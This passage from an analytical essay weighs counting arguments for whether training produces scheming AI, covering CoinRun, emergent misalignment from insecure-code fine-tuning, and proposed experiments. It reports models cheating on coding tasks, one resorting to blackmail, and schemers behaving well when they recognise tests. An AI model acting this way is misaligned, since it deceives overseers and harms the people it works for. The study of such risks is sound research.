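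A larger gap separates this calculation from real networks, whose training does not draw random bits. Hubinger used idealised programs to show how to count correctly, and he agreed that it is hard to connect the preferences of actual networks with a high-level behaviour like deception. Alex Turner wrote two papers on whether AI systems would tend to seek power, and he now calls them irrelevant counting arguments. He concludes that the case for scheming loses nearly all its support. One would need to know how much of the space of parameter settings leads to scheming, allowing for settings that compute the same thing, and nobody can yet estimate that.

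Turner is right that the measurement is missing. But without this argument, the probability of scheming still depends on other evidence and need not be near zero. Turner also limits his claim to models that are pretrained and then lightly adjusted using human feedback, and excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. Developers now train many models to carry out long tasks, so his conclusion covers less of current practice than it did when he wrote it in 2024.

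### Whether friendly goals are always rare

A commenter in the 2026 discussion of Bertrand's paradox accepted that no distribution of goals is uniquely correct, but argued that the choice hardly matters. The three answers about the chord differ by a factor of two at most. The commenter argued that nearly any natural distribution over possible goals gives friendly ones a tiny share of the probability, unless someone builds specific information about friendliness into it. Others had made the same reply to Belrose and Pope.

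The author responded that this just applies a counting argument to distributions. Very few of the possible genomes that would produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would also give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The important factor is how hard it is to set up a process that reliably leads to the desired result, and we can't determine that from the share of all possibilities that have that result.

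The commenter largely agreed, and said that most of the work is finding out how training changes the starting odds. For illustration, the commenter put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹. Overcoming those odds takes about 33,000 bits of relevant information, or roughly four kilobytes, and training sets contain far more data than that. But examples on which a friendly model and a schemer would behave identically supply none of the relevant bits, no matter how many there are.

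Gyges likewise argues that the information comes from the training data, which people mostly wrote, and from earlier AI systems, which developers can study. The minds people can build are a small and unusual part of all possible minds. Gyges quotes a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky considers every mind that a trillion bits can describe and says that any generalisation about them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. Gyges objects, as with creationism, that nobody draws from that space blindly.

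Gyges thinks counting has always been the core of MIRI's position. That seems too strong for the 2025 book, because its argument about evolution describes a mechanism. It is still a fair objection to the book's near-certainty. Human data also does not settle which goal a model learns. A text about a con artist and a text about a nurse both carry information about human values, and Gyges grants that many values concerning humans are bad for them. Gyges also grants that gradual progress can go badly wrong if researchers misjudge how large a step they have taken.

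### Experiments on which goal a network learns

The wrong goal in the CoinRun study was easy to correct, according to a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, who said that moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to make the network go for the coin. Astronomically many strange rules would still have fitted all the levels, including the altered ones, but the network didn't learn any of them. A few examples that separated two plausible goals therefore had more effect than the number of possible rules would suggest.

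Byrnes replies that this is weak evidence about schemers, because no CoinRun network could work out that it was in training and decide to collect coins for some other purpose. Moving the coin would not distinguish a schemer from a system whose goal was the coin, since a schemer would go for the coin wherever it was.

Larger models also learn unintended behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares list several cases from 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks and Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail. They take these as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviour is recognisably human and rare. Both points count against the idea that training is equally likely to produce any possible goal, since it would then almost never produce something as familiar as blackmail. But a commenter on their essay pointed out that familiar motives can still be dangerous.

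Betley and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in 2025. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to programming, even though it could have fitted the training examples by changing only the code it wrote. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was equally flawed.

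The same outputs therefore led to different behaviour elsewhere, depending on what the context implied about the reason for them. Counting possible functions or goals would not have predicted this. The result suggests that developers can influence which motive a model learns, deliberately or by accident, by changing the examples around a behaviour. The experiment does not show that the model had a long-term goal or was hiding one.

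### What would settle the rest

If scheming is a good strategy for many goals, the first three steps of Carlsmith's argument can be true, but the fourth does not follow from them. To replace the fourth step, researchers would need to know how often training produces schemers among models capable of scheming, and they can investigate parts of that question with experiments.

Researchers could train many copies of a model with different random seeds on data that fits two goals equally well. They could then count how often each goal appears and how many examples that distinguish the two goals must be added to change the result. They could also build schemers on purpose and compare them with ordinary models that score equally well. The method that Scherlis and Belrose used on a poisoned image network could estimate whether the schemers have less volume around them, and timing the models would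 show how much longer the extra reasoning takes. A schemer built on purpose may differ from one that arises by itself, so these comparisons would be indirect.

The order of events during training also matters. If a model has learned the intended goal before it understands that it is in training, it has no reason to start scheming, and examples that separate the intended goal from others still work. Researchers can check for this order by testing saved versions of the model from different points in training. Behaviour is less reliable evidence in later versions, because a model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason alone. Researchers would then have to examine the model's internal calculations or give it a fake opportunity to escape that it cannot distinguish from a real one.
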